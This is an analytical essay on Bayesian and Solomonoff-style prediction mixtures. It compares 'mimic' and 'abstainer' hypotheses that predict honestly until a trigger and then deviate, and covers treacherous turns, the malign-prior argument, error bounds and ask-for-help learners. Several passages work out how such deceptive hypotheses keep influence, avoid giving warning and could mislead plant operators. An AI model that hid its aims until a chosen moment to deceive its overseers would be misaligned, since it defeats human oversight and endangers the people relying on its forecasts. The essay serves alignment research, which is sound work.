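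One answer is that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, since a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and reuse the definition. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* concludes that grue matters less as learning problems grow, but concedes that vocabulary could still affect a prediction about the next emerald. The constant is important for a mimic because twenty bits, though negligible in a description of a million bits, can change r by a factor of a million.

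Another answer is that all of Solomonoff's priors come to agree given enough data, but a learner may need to get past the trigger before it has enough. *Law without law* (2017) considers a yes-or-no test and a second test that gives the same answers for the first N observations, where N is very large, and the opposite answers afterwards. A convergence theorem applies to both without contradiction because it concerns only what happens after sufficiently many observations. It doesn't settle which answer to bet on before N. Neth adds that computable approximations to Solomonoff's mixture, which are all that anyone could run, don't always converge with one another.

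Sober thinks the preference for green has to come from elsewhere. We expect emeralds to be alike in colour because we believe that they are alike in physical structure and that structure determines colour. These beliefs are already assumptions about the future. He doubts that the two generalisations have objective prior probabilities unless some chance process determines the colours of emeralds. On this view, a simplicity prior also builds in an assumption about the world, through the choice of machine. That seems right, though someone who uses an ordinary programming language is hardly choosing at random, and designing a machine on which grue has the shorter description would take some effort.

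### Patched and reasoning mimics

Neth's second program and the grue hypothesis are both patched mimics. A patched mimic is the truth's program plus an exception that specifies the trigger and what to predict there. Before the trigger, it runs the truth's program, so it copies the truth exactly.

A reasoning mimic contains an agent, or a simulation of agents, that works out what the truth would predict. The mimic gives those probabilities until the trigger, then gives probabilities that serve the agent's goals. Examples would be a program that simulates the beings in the malign-prior argument, or a learned system that understood its training and planned a treacherous turn. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls such a system a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer produced by a learning process. The program doesn't need to specify the trigger, because the agent can recognise a suitable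 occasion when it arrives.

The constant ratio applies to both kinds, because it depends only on predictions. But a reasoning mimic has to work out the right predictions, and its mistakes reduce its weight like any other deviation. An agent that was permanently off by one percentage point on even-odds events would have almost no weight left after a million rounds. An agent that learns can keep much more. If it uses its own Bayesian mixture, in which the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand, then by Solomonoff's bound it would typically keep at least about a thousandth of its initial ratio, and almost all of the loss would come while it was still learning.

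The two constructions may also differ greatly in description length, and therefore in the value of r. A patched mimic's description must include the truth's program and the exception, while a reasoning mimic's must include whatever produces the agent and directs its output to the right sequence.

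## Which of the two has more say when the trigger arrives?

An abstainer reaches its trigger with its prior weight, while a mimic reaches it with a weight in fixed ratio to the truth's. A hypothesis's influence in that round is its vote, which is its share of the total weight of the hypotheses that predict. These two rules alone don't determine which vote is larger, because that also depends on the prior weights and on how much the mixture has learned.

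Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison. Chiang and Wyeth come close in a post on sleeping experts and Solomonoff's mixture, but they bound total losses and don't compare votes. The mixtures below are worked examples, not results from the literature.

### Equal prior weights

Mixture A contains the truth with a prior weight of 0.01, a mimic with 0.001, and rivals with the remaining 0.989. The rivals give every outcome a probability of one half. The truth and the mimic predict each outcome with certainty, and they are right. After ten outcomes the rivals have lost a factor of 1,024 relative to both, so the mimic's weight is

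0.001 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.989/1,024) = 0.084

As the outcomes continue, the last term approaches zero and the mimic's weight approaches 0.001/0.011, or 1/11. An abstainer with the same prior weight would still have a weight of 0.001, however many outcomes pass before its trigger. All the other hypotheses are awake at its trigger, so its vote is also 0.001. The mimic ends up with about 91 times as much say.

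A vote moves the forecast by its size times the distance between the false prediction and the forecast of the rest of the mixture. Suppose the truth gives an event probability 1 and the deviation gives it probability 0. Once the rivals have lost their weight, the mimic lowers the mixture's forecast to 0.909, while the abstainer lowers it only to 0.999.

The mimic gains weight because it receives a share of what its rivals lose. The abstainer gets none of it, because dividing by the mixture's probability keeps the total weight of the awake hypotheses constant. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) uses the same normalisation and explains that it prevents "overfitting" to experts that have slept for many rounds.

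Without the division, each awake hypothesis would have its weight multiplied by the probability it gave the outcome. After ten outcomes the truth would still have a weight of 0.01 and the rivals about 0.001, so an abstainer with a weight of 0.001 would have a vote of 0.084, the same as the mimic. Leaving a sleeper's weight unchanged would then credit it with perfect predictions. If the truth were a fair coin, its weight would halve with every flip, so the abstainer's weight relative to the truth would double with every flip it slept through.

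### Counting the bits

Equal prior weights are a strange assumption under a simplicity prior. A patched mimic's description contains the truth's program as well as the exception, while an abstainer's needs only the exception because it makes no predictions before the trigger. Chiang and Wyeth count bits much as we do for the mimic: for a hypothesis that switches between several environments, they add the bits for the switching times to the bits for each environment. Comparing the mimic with the abstainer requires assuming that the prior treats specialists and full hypotheses alike and measures both in the same language.

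In Mixture A, the truth's weight of 0.01 corresponds to a description of 6.6 bits. The mimic has a tenth of that weight, so its exception takes another 3.3 bits. An abstainer with the same exception needs only those 3.3 bits, so it would start with a weight of 0.1. Mixture B therefore has the truth at 0.01, the abstainer at 0.1 and rivals at 0.89. The truth takes over the rivals' weight as before, but the awake hypotheses never have more than 0.9 between them. The abstainer reaches its trigger with a vote of 0.1, slightly above the mimic's limit of 1/11, or about 0.091, in Mixture A.

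| | Mimic in Mixture A | Abstainer in Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the truth | 6.6 | 0 |
| Bits for the exception | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Prior weight | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Bits earned by predicting | 6.5 | 0 |
| Vote once the mixture has learned | 0.091 | 0.1 |

A hypothesis gains one bit each time its weight doubles, which happens when it gives the outcomes twice the probability that the mixture gave them. The mimic starts with 6.6 bits less weight because it includes a copy of the truth, but it regains almost all of them by predicting well. The abstainer has no such copy, so it avoids that initial loss but gains nothing before the trigger. Neither regains the bits it lost for including the exception until the trigger arrives, because the exception doesn't affect any prediction before then.

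The small gap that remains comes from including the mimic's own weight in the total. If the exception takes d bits, the abstainer's vote is 2^−d. The mimic has 2^−d times the truth's weight, so its vote is 2^−d/(1 + 2^−d). The difference is negligible for long exceptions. With a 100-bit truth and a 30-bit exception, the mimic starts with a weight of 2^−130 and the abstainer with 2^−30, but both eventually have a vote of about one in a billion.

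*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a Bayesian learner will favour honest theories because describing an exception takes extra bits. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" divide a theory's prior by 1,024, and elaborate behaviour would probably need many more. This penalty applies to both strategies, and it limits a mimic with exactly ten extra bits to a vote of at most 1/1,025. The paper also argues that adding agentic behaviour risks making a theory's predictions worse on real data, which would be a second penalty. That seems plausible for an agent built into a causal model. But before the trigger, a patched mimic runs the truth's program unchanged and an abstainer makes no predictions, so neither incurs the second penalty.

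The exception's description must also specify when it applies, and few triggers have short descriptions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth points out that a hypothesis in which simulators interfere with our observations needs a pointer to the moment of interference. At most 1,024 of the first million rounds can have a trigger that takes ten bits or fewer to describe. Wyeth concludes that moments with simple descriptions eventually become rare. But he doesn't think this answers the malign-prior argument, because the pointer's length grows very slowly and the important moments may be among the simple ones.

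Even a vote of one in a billion may matter if enough depends on it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses such votes deliberately. Its agent plans with a universal mixture of environments, and it can't rule out that an event that hasn't happened yet will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. An environment where that happens is in effect a patched mimic of the true one, and its small vote can lower the agent's expected reward so far that the agent defers to a mentor. For example, a vote of one in a thousand and a loss of 10,000 make an expected loss of 10. Without such a safeguard, the same multiplication could let a hypothesis with very little weight determine what a system does.

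### The general gap

The near-tie depends on the assumption that the exception takes the same length to describe with or without the truth's program. The description will often be shorter with the program. If the trigger is the next total solar eclipse, for example, a mimic whose copy of the truth includes the motions of the sun and moon can refer to them, while an abstainer that works out the date for itself has to describe them from scratch.

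Algorithmic information theory measures this saving. Write K(T) for the length of the shortest program for the truth, K(E) for that of the exception, and K(E | T) for the length of the shortest program that produces the exception when it gets the truth's shortest program for free. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare such lengths with Shannon's measure of information, which concerns averages over a random source instead of individual objects. The lengths obey a chain rule:

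K(T, E) = K(T) + K(E | T), up to a constant

A patched mimic has to specify both T and E, so its prior weight is about 2 to the power −K(T, E). Dividing by the truth's weight, 2 to the power −K(T), leaves a prior ratio of 2 to the power −K(E | T). That is also the mimic's vote once the mixture has learned the truth, provided the vote is small. The abstainer's vote is 2 to the power −K(E). So the mimic's vote exceeds the abstainer's by a factor of 2^I, where

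I = K(E) − K(E | T)

This is the mutual information between the truth and the exception, which is the information that the truth carries about the trigger and the deviation. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes mutual information as the number of bits that two objects can share when we describe them jointly.

Apart from the constant, I can't be negative, because a program given the truth can always ignore it. It also can't exceed K(T), because an abstainer can always include a copy of the truth's program, run it silently and use it to construct the deviation. The two small mixtures illustrate these extremes. In Mixture B the abstainer's exception shares nothing with the truth, so I is zero. In Mixture A the abstainer needs the whole truth, so its program is as long as the mimic's and it starts with the same weight, 0.001. I is then 6.6 bits and 2^I is 100, or 91 after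 allowing for the mimic's own share of the total.

The constant matters here, as the choice of language did for grue. If "sleep until" takes ten fewer bits to write than "copy this program until" in the chosen language, the abstainer's weight relative to the mimic's rises by a factor of about a thousand. The theory therefore gives an exact tie only in examples that leave out such overheads. The formula also covers only patched mimics, and does not settle whether something simpler than the truth could copy its predictions.

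### How the votes change over time

While the mixture is learning, the mimic's vote is the truth's current weight times the ratio of the mimic's prior to the truth's, and the abstainer's vote stays at 2^−K(E). The mimic's vote therefore becomes the larger one when the truth's weight passes 2^−I.

Suppose the truth takes 100 bits to describe. The exception takes 30 bits by itself but only 20 given the truth, so the two share 10 bits. Nearly all the initial weight belongs to a rival that gives each outcome probability one half, while the truth predicts every outcome with certainty. The values in the table are approximate.

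| Rounds so far | Truth's weight | Mimic's vote | Abstainer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^−100 | 2^−120 | 2^−30 |
| 50 | 2^−50 | 2^−70 | 2^−30 |
| 90 | 2^−10 | 2^−30 | 2^−30 |
| 100 | 2^−1 | 2^−21 | 2^−30 |
| 120 | 1 | 2^−20 | 2^−30 |

The abstainer starts with vastly more influence than the mimic. The two are equal after 90 rounds, when the truth still has only a thousandth of the weight. Soon afterwards the mimic has a thousand times as much influence as the abstainer, and the ratio stays there. If the exception shared nothing with the truth, the mimic's influence would approach the abstainer's only as the truth's weight approached one, and would never exceed it.

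How quickly the truth overtakes its rivals depends on how much their predictions differ. In Mixture A, the truth needs seven outcomes when it predicts with certainty. If the truth is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, its expected log loss per flip is only 0.02 lower than a fair coin's, so it typically needs about 230 flips. An abstainer whose trigger comes in the first hundred or so flips then has a large advantage over the mimic.

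An early lead matters less than it seems, however, because the mixture has learned little by then. In Mixture B, suppose the abstainer wakes in the first round and gives probability 0 to an event that has probability 1 under the truth. The other hypotheses would together have given it 0.51, and the abstainer lowers that to 0.46. After the mixture has learned, the same vote lowers a forecast of 1 to 0.9. People should not trust the mixture's forecast much in round one, with or without the abstainer, but by the time of the later error the mixture has a good record and people have reason to rely on it. In the long term, then, the comparison between the two strategies depends on the shared information, not on the abstainer's head start.

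### When the deviation needs knowledge

The exception "in round one million, predict a zero" takes few bits and refers to nothing in the world. A deviation intended to cause a particular harm would usually refer to a great deal. For example, a mixture might predict the instrument readings in a chemical plant, and one of its hypotheses might deviate when the pressure approaches a dangerous level, predicting a reading that would persuade the operators to leave a valve closed. That hypothesis has to encode how the pressure behaves, what the operators look at and which values would alarm them.

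Suppose this exception takes 1,000 bits to describe from nothing, and 970 of them are facts about the plant and its operators that the truth's program also contains. The mimic needs only 30 bits more than the truth, so its vote approaches one in a billion. The abstainer needs all 1,000 bits, so its vote is 2^−1,000. The mimic's program contains the same 970 bits, but they also make its ordinary forecasts accurate, which offsets the penalty for their length before the trigger arrives. The abstainer makes no ordinary forecasts, so nothing offsets its penalty. The tie in Mixture B therefore holds for blunt deviations but fails badly for well-aimed ones.

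An abstainer can't learn more about the plant just by computing for longer. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* states that processing can't create algorithmic information, so a fixed program working only on its own description gains no information about the plant that the description didn't already contain. The information has to come from outside, as it does when a specialist learns from all the data while it sleeps, a case Koolen and van Erven describe. Such an abstainer could build a model from years of the plant's readings without ever announcing a forecast, then use it once to choose a harmful prediction.

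Its description needs to contain only a method of learning and what to do with the result. Write h for the history before the trigger, which every hypothesis gets for free. Then, up to a constant,

K(E | h) ≤ K(T | h) + K(E | T, h)

The last term is the number of bits a mimic needs to specify the exception, given the same history. The silent learner therefore needs at most K(T | h) more bits than the mimic, where K(T | h) is the number of bits needed to work out the truth from the history. When the history is short, this can be nearly all of K(T). After enough data, it may be little more than the length of a general learning program. If a 200-bit program could learn the 970 bits about the plant, the abstainer would need 230 bits instead of 1,000. The mimic would still be ahead by a factor of 2^200, but the gap would no longer depend on how complicated the plant was.

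An abstainer can make errors while it learns without losing weight, because its predictions aren't scored until it wakes. A mimic that makes the same errors loses some of its weight relative to the truth's. But the abstainer can still wake too soon, with its weight intact, before it has learned to predict well.

All of this assumes a prior that gives a hypothesis less weight for each bit of knowledge it contains. In the game that Freund and colleagues study, an adversary supplies the specialists' predictions and the prior weights can be anything, so a specialist with an expertly chosen deviation may start with as much weight as one with a random deviation. Similarly, if a designer combines a hundred trained models with equal weights, each starts with a weight of 0.01 regardless of the knowledge it contains. An abstainer among them would have 0.01 of the vote at its trigger if all the others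 were awake. The designer therefore can't rely on a simplicity prior to make well-informed abstainers rare.

### When nearly everyone else is asleep

Every calculation so far has assumed that all the hypotheses apart from the abstainer are awake at the trigger. In general, an abstainer with weight w has the vote

w ÷ (w + weight of the others that are awake)

If other specialists hold half of the mixture's weight and are all asleep, the abstainer's share of the vote doubles. A mimic doesn't gain in this way, because its weight matters mainly relative to the truth's. The truth is awake whenever the mimic is, so the ratio of their weights doesn't depend on how many others are asleep.

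In a mixture made up entirely of specialists, such as the word-based predictors that sort news articles, the abstainer can be the only one awake. If an article contains none of the usual words, it may wake a single specialist with a weight of one in a million. That specialist then has all of the awake weight, so the mixture's forecast is the same as its prediction. The length of its description, which mattered greatly under the simplicity prior, has no effect on the forecast.

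A specialist that wakes alone also loses no weight when it is wrong. In the algorithm of Chernov and Vovk, an awake specialist loses weight only by doing worse than the learner, and here the learner makes the same forecast as the specialist. The specialist can make the same false prediction with the same weight the next time it wakes alone.

One competent specialist is enough to restore the penalty. Suppose the abstainer gives an event a probability of 0.01, while an honest specialist with a weight of one in ten million is also awake and gives it 0.99. The abstainer is ten times as heavy, so its vote is 10/11 and the mixture's forecast is about 0.1. When the event happens, the abstainer's weight falls to about a tenth of its previous value and the honest specialist's rises about tenfold. In the next round with the same two awake, the abstainer's vote is about 0.09. This correction comes too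 late if the decision that mattered depended on the first forecast, which was badly wrong.

The guarantee that Freund and colleagues prove for groups of specialists is also weaker when few are awake. If the same fraction of the group's weight is awake in every round, the limit on how far the mixture's loss can exceed the group's is inversely proportional to that fraction. With 1% awake, the limit is a hundred times higher than with everyone awake.

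This can't happen once a mixture has learned a truth that it contains. The truth is always awake, and by then it has nearly all the weight that the awake hypotheses started with, so the abstainer in Mixture B can't rise above its 0.1. The danger is greatest where no full hypothesis predicts well, which is also where people have the strongest reason to use specialists. A mimic would do well there too if it were the only hypothesis in the mixture that predicted as the data-generating process does. It would gain its rivals' weight and have almost the whole vote at the trigger.

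The learner can compute the total awake weight before it predicts, so it could withhold its forecast or ask a person when that total is very small. No similar check works on a mimic, which is awake in every round and indistinguishable from the truth until its trigger.

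## How much harm do the error bounds leave room for?

No check can identify a mimic before its trigger, so any general protection has to come from the error bounds. These limit the mixture's total excess loss over the truth, however many hypotheses deviate and whenever they do. So far we have followed one deviator (an abstainer or a mimic) at a time. A large mixture would contain many deviators with different triggers, and each false prediction changes the weights for the next.

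### What all the deviators can cost together

Suppose the mixture has learned the truth, so its ordinary rivals have almost no weight left. To find the largest possible loss, let the truth predict every outcome with certainty, and let each deviator give probability zero to the outcome that occurs at its trigger.

For mimics, it is easiest to count weight in multiples of the truth's weight. The truth then has 1 and the mimics together have R, their total prior ratio. When a mimic with ratio r reaches its trigger, the truth and the waiting mimics all predict correctly, so the mixture gives what happens the probability (1 + R − r)/(1 + R). Its log loss is

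ln(1 + R) − ln(1 + R − r)

The mimic then drops out, which leaves a total of 1 + R − r for the next trigger. The next loss therefore starts with ln(1 + R − r), the same term this loss subtracts, so the two cancel in the sum. Once every mimic has deviated, only the truth's 1 remains, and its logarithm is zero, so the total loss is ln(1 + R).

If the deviators are abstainers with a total weight of V, the truth has 1 − V after learning. When an abstainer with weight v wakes alone, the mixture gives what happens the probability (1 − V)/(1 − V + v), so the loss is

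ln(1 − V + v) − ln(1 − V)

The abstainer's weight goes to the truth, because the update keeps the total weight of the awake hypotheses constant. The truth therefore has weight 1 − V + v at the start of the next trigger, and the logarithms cancel as before. After the last trigger the truth has all the weight, and the total loss is ln(1/(1 − V)).

The two totals are equal when V = R/(1 + R). That fraction is the mimics' share of the mixture's weight after learning, so two groups that have equal weight then can cause the same total log loss. Both totals are the usual ln(1/w) bound, where w is the truth's weight after learning instead of before it. They are maximums, since a trigger that never arrives causes no loss.

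They can also be far smaller than the original bound. A truth 100 bits long allows the mixture a lifetime excess loss of 69. If the mimics' total prior ratio is 2^−20, they can account for an excess loss of only about 0.000001 once the mixture has learned. Most of the 69 covers the early rounds, when wrong hypotheses that aren't mimics still have weight. But someone who knows only the 69 can't tell how much of that loss is still to come.

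### Nine deviators

Suppose the mixture contains only the truth and nine deviators, each with a weight of 0.1, and each deviator has its own trigger. If the deviators are mimics, R is 9, and if they are abstainers, V is 0.9, so the total loss is ln 10, or 2.30, in both cases. The table gives the mixture's probability for what happens at each trigger, and the resulting loss.

| Trigger | Forecast with mimics | Loss | Forecast with abstainers | Loss |
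|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The losses are the same for mimics and abstainers, but in reverse order. At the first trigger, one mimic deviates while the other eight still vote for the truth, so nine correct predictors oppose it. By the ninth trigger the other mimics are gone, and only the truth opposes the last one. Waiting abstainers don't vote, so only the truth opposes the first one to wake, with equal weight. The truth gains 0.1 from every abstainer that fails, so its weight is 0.9 when the ninth wakes.

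Mimics therefore give people less warning than abstainers do. With abstainers, the largest error comes first and shows that something is wrong with the mixture. With mimics, the early errors are small enough to pass for ordinary inaccuracy, and each one increases the influence of every remaining mimic. Someone who checked the mixture after five mimics had deviated would find that it had never given the actual outcome a probability below 0.83, and might reasonably but wrongly expect no larger errors.

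If all nine deviators had the same trigger, the difference between mimics and abstainers would disappear. In either case, the mixture would assign the actual outcome a probability of 0.1, and the whole loss of ln 10 would occur in one round. The bound allows either this or nine smaller errors.

### What log loss leaves out

A forecast of 0.5 for something certain incurs a log loss of 0.69, whether it concerns a light shower or a valve in a chemical plant. If a mixture makes one such forecast in a million rounds and predicts everything else perfectly, its average loss is 0.0000007 per round. By that measure it is an excellent predictor, even if the one bad forecast caused an explosion.

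The bound does limit how often this can happen. A forecast counts as bad here if it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less when the true hypothesis gave it probability 1. Each bad forecast uses up at least ln 2 of the total error the bound allows, so if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, there can be at most log₂(1/w) of them. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, that is at most 100 bad forecasts over an infinite future. Few real forecasters could promise as much, but the bound doesn't limit which forecasts are bad, and they could be the ones behind someone's hundred most important decisions.

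After learning, the limit on bad forecasts caused by mimics is log₂(1 + R). If R is below 1, there can't be any, because the mimics that deviate at a given moment would have to weigh at least as much as the truth to bring a certain event down to even odds. The same arithmetic limits the damage when the stakes are limited. Suppose the damage in each round is the amount at stake multiplied by the probability that the mixture misplaces. The misplaced probability is never larger than the log loss, so the total damage is at most

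largest stake × ln(1 + R)

If no single decision can cost more than a trillion dollars and R is one in a billion, all the mimics together can cause an expected loss of at most about $1,000. If R is 0.1, the limit is about $95 billion. So a bound on log loss gives a bound on harm only if someone can limit both the stakes and R. How large R could be is a separate dispute.

Harm need not be proportional to the misplaced probability. Suppose a plant shuts down whenever the forecast chance of a leak is at least 1%. The true chance is 1.0005%, but a mimic with a weight of 0.001 in the mixture puts it at zero. The mixture's forecast falls to 0.9995%, so the plant stays open. That is only slightly worse than closing if the operators chose the 1% threshold because the expected losses from closing and staying open are equal there, but it could be much worse if they chose a round number without much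 thought.

### Do the bounds rule out a predictor with goals?

Two commenters disagreed about this in 2025 under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One defended a version of Solomonoff's mixture that a computer could run in principle. It gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length N and excludes programs that run for too long. Simple predictors still get more weight, because if a predictor needs only M bits, the other N − M bits can take any values, so the predictor appears about 2^(N−M) times. The defender pointed out that this mixture has the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's. Its extra error compared with any efficient predictor within the limits, measured in bits, is at most the length of that predictor's description.

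The other commenter doubted that such a mixture would be safe to use. They argued that limits on running time would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the programs that did well would be efficient learning algorithms instead of descriptions of the world. They asked how we could know that these algorithms would generalise well and have no goals of their own. The defender pointed to the error bounds. The sceptic replied that the bounds were useless here because they were asymptotic or average-case, and a program with goals can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. The sceptic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out such programs.

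The defender answered that the bound limits the total expected error over all data points. The sceptic knew that, but replied that programs with goals also have very low average error, so they easily satisfy the bound and can choose when to err. The exchange about the bound ended there.

The defender was right that the bound holds after any number of rounds, not just asymptotically, and it limits the combined effect of all the programs that choose when to err. But it limits the mixture's loss, and a program that has not yet deviated has added nothing to that loss. So the bound can't exclude such programs, as the sceptic said, though it can make them harmless if their combined weight is small relative to that of a good honest predictor. The sceptic didn't expect it to be small, because a learning algorithm can easily have a shorter description than a moderately complex world.

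The sceptic's other objection holds even if that weight is small. A hypothesis can make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. Suppose it falsely predicts that opening a valve would burst a tank, and the operators leave the valve closed because of that forecast. The learner never observes what happens when the valve is open, so the hypothesis loses no weight and can repeat the prediction the next day. Its weight doesn't grow, but the bound on the total no longer applies, because it covers only forecasts whose outcomes the learner observes.

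The bound also doesn't limit the harm from forecasts that make themselves true. If a mixture's forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, the bank fails and the mixture's log loss is low. The sceptic listed such forecasts among those a safe predictor must avoid. A low log loss can't show that a predictor avoids them, because it measures only how well the forecast matched the outcome, not whether a different forecast would have led to a better outcome.

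The defender also conceded that the proof assumes each program only outputs predictions, whereas a program running on a real computer might try to exploit the hardware.

### The price of a trigger

Under the simplicity prior, specifying round n as the trigger takes K(n) bits, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. The trigger's share of the weight is 2^−K(n). The shares for all rounds add up to at most 1, so most triggers must take many bits to specify. An arbitrary round in the first trillion takes about 40 bits, compared with about 20 for one in the first million.

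Memorable moments have much shorter descriptions, because people remember a moment for some simple property, such as being the first launch of a rocket or the largest order a factory has ever received. A program can use the same property to recognise the moment in the data. Wyeth suggests that a short description could serve as the definition of a pivotal moment, although he reserves the term for moments that the simulators in the malign-prior argument also care about. But some important decisions are hard to describe. A routine maintenance order that leads to an accident years later may look like thousands of others when someone signs it.

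Triggers that take few bits to specify also become rarer over time, because the number of short programs is limited. Among all future rounds, only about a million can have triggers that take 20 bits or less, which is at most a thousandth of the first billion rounds and a millionth of the first trillion. The same limit applies to triggers that are patterns in the data.

Wyeth uses this counting argument to answer a point by Wei Dai. If we lived in a malign-prior simulation, the simulators would interfere after an important decision, so every decision that passes without interference should count against the idea. Wei Dai replied that the simulators can end a simulation some time after interfering and use the computing power to start another, based on a history with no interference so far. The simulations' combined weight would then never fall relative to the real world's, however long nothing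 unusual happened.

Wyeth answers by treating all the simulations with the same physics as one hypothesis in which the moment of interference is uncertain. This hypothesis loses weight whenever a likely moment passes without interference, and since such moments become rare, the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. The arithmetic of triggers supports Wyeth, because restarted simulations are just more mimics with later triggers, and the prior has only a finite amount of weight to divide among them.

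The word "eventually" is a problem because the total share of the triggers still to come shrinks to zero more slowly than any rate that a computer program can calculate. Suppose someone claims that the triggers after round t have a total share of at most f(t), where f is a computable formula that falls steadily to zero. Consider the round just after f first drops below 2^−1000. A short program can find that round by calculating f until the condition holds. If the program for f and the number 1,000 take 220 bits between them, the round's share is at least 2^−220. But under the claim, that round and all later ones together have a share of less than 2^−1000, so the claim is false.

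The same refutation works with any other power of two in place of 1,000. The program for f has a constant length, and writing a number k in a form that marks its own end takes about 2 log₂ k bits. For large enough k, the round's share is therefore above 2^−k, so every computable formula eventually falls below the true total.

A short program can have a trigger that is extremely far away. For example, the busy beaver number BB(20) is the largest number of steps that a machine with 20 internal states can take before it halts, among machines that do halt. A program only a few hundred bits long can print BB(20) zeros and then switch to ones, by simulating the machine that takes that many steps and counting them. No learner could reach that trigger in practice.

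Waiting for more data therefore helps, because each trigger that passes removes a deviator or most of its weight. But no program can take a tolerance, such as one in a million, and compute how many rounds will bring the remaining weight below it. Wyeth accepts that fear of interference could affect the predictor's behaviour for many years, especially around important decisions.

The remaining weight can still be small even if it shrinks slowly. If the total prior ratio R starts at one in a billion, it stays below that however long the triggers take to arrive. The slow rate matters when R starts high, because then nobody can calculate how long a learner must run before its forecasts are safe to use.

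### Averaging and following the leader

All these bounds assume a learner that averages over hypotheses. Many practical learners end up with a single hypothesis, and training a neural network is more like searching for one good hypothesis than averaging over all of them. Suppose a learner always follows the hypothesis with the most weight. If all hypotheses predict with certainty and the truth has prior weight w, up to 1/w − 1 others can weigh at least as much. The learner can be following each of these when its trigger arrives, so it can make about 1/w errors.

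For a truth with a weight of one in a million, that is 999,999 errors. A mixture that averages would have a total log loss of at most 13.8 and make at most 19 bad forecasts, as defined above. The numbers differ because an average uses the votes of all the mimics that haven't deviated yet, while a learner that follows the leader ignores them.

In the example with nine mimics, a learner that followed the leader and always broke ties the wrong way would make nine errors. The average always gives the actual outcome a probability of at least one half. If the nine deviators were abstainers and the learner followed the heaviest hypothesis awake, it would make only one error, when the first abstainer tied with the truth. After that, the truth would have a weight of at least 0.2 and would always be the heaviest hypothesis awake.

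A learner that keeps only one hypothesis needs a forecast from it in every round, so it can't select a pure abstainer. Letting the abstainer copy the mixture doesn't help, because there are no other hypotheses to supply a forecast. The designer could add forecasts for the rounds in which it abstains, but that would make it a full hypothesis. A mimic already forecasts in every round, so the learner can select it unchanged.

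Averaging has its own weakness when one outcome is much worse than the others. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, only one of which is correct. If the member with the correct theory is outnumbered on whether an action is harmful, an equal vote understates the danger. For example, if the true theory predicts certain harm and nine equally weighted mimics predict none, the average puts the chance of harm at 0.1. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the theory that predicts the most harm instead, after weighting each theory by its plausibility. This protects against mimics that predict harmful actions are safe, but a mimic can also predict that a safe action is harmful, and a sufficiently cautious learner would then reject an action it should have taken.

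### N hypotheses that each err once

Some learners, such as the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), ask a person for help when their leading hypotheses disagree. Paul Christiano asked how often such a learner would need help, and described a case in which it would need help a very large number of times.

Suppose a learner has N hypotheses about what a human would do, one of them correct, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the truth disagrees. At each of the others, one false hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, while all the other hypotheses, including the truth, recommend it. At every decision, the learner sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest and can't tell whether that hypothesis is the truth, so it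 has to ask roughly N times. If the hypotheses start with equal weights w, N is 1/w, so the number of questions grows like the errors of a learner that follows the leader.

An averaging learner that never asked would satisfy its error bound in this case and still cause the catastrophe. If the exceptional decision, where the majority is wrong, came first, the mixture would give the right action a probability of 1/N. The log loss would be ln N, exactly what the bound allows, and it would all come from that decision. With a thousand hypotheses, the loss would be 6.9, and the mixture would give the catastrophic action a probability of 99.9%.

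Michael Cohen accepted the calculation and added that the bound he had proved was worse than 1/w, but he thought the case far-fetched. If a learner's first observation were a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth would probably have predicted something else. One observation would then remove about half of them, and while this continued, the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The halving might stop once the remaining hypotheses could all predict well. From then on, the number of questions would depend on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses had relative to the truth, rather than on the truth's tiny prior weight.

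Cohen also doubted that treacherous hypotheses would spread their errors out. Some occasions offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses would deviate on the same ones, and a single question could expose all of them. Spreading the errors out would take more of the human's time, but the agent inside any one hypothesis would gain nothing by choosing a worse occasion to help the others. Christiano replied that a competent agent would choose a different occasion if the learner was almost sure to ask on the best one. He argued that a learner willing to ask a billion times, and facing a billion such agents, should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity offered.

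Cohen answered that the learner doesn't have to guess which occasions the agents will choose, because it asks when it sees the disagreement. That seems right if the learner can ask every question it needs to. Christiano's argument applies when questions are limited. The number of separate hypotheses then matters as well as their total weight. One question is enough to expose a single treacherous hypothesis, however much weight it has. But if its program is 100 bits shorter than the truth's, bits can be added in about 2^100 ways without exceeding the truth's length. Versions whose extra bits set different triggers may each need their own question.

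Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of alignment, sketched a rule for asking that separates these costs. It assumes that the human's action is always 0 or 1 and that every hypothesis predicts it with certainty. The designer must also know a lower bound δ on the truth's prior weight and an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses. The learner discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all the surviving hypotheses agree, it takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it asks the human.

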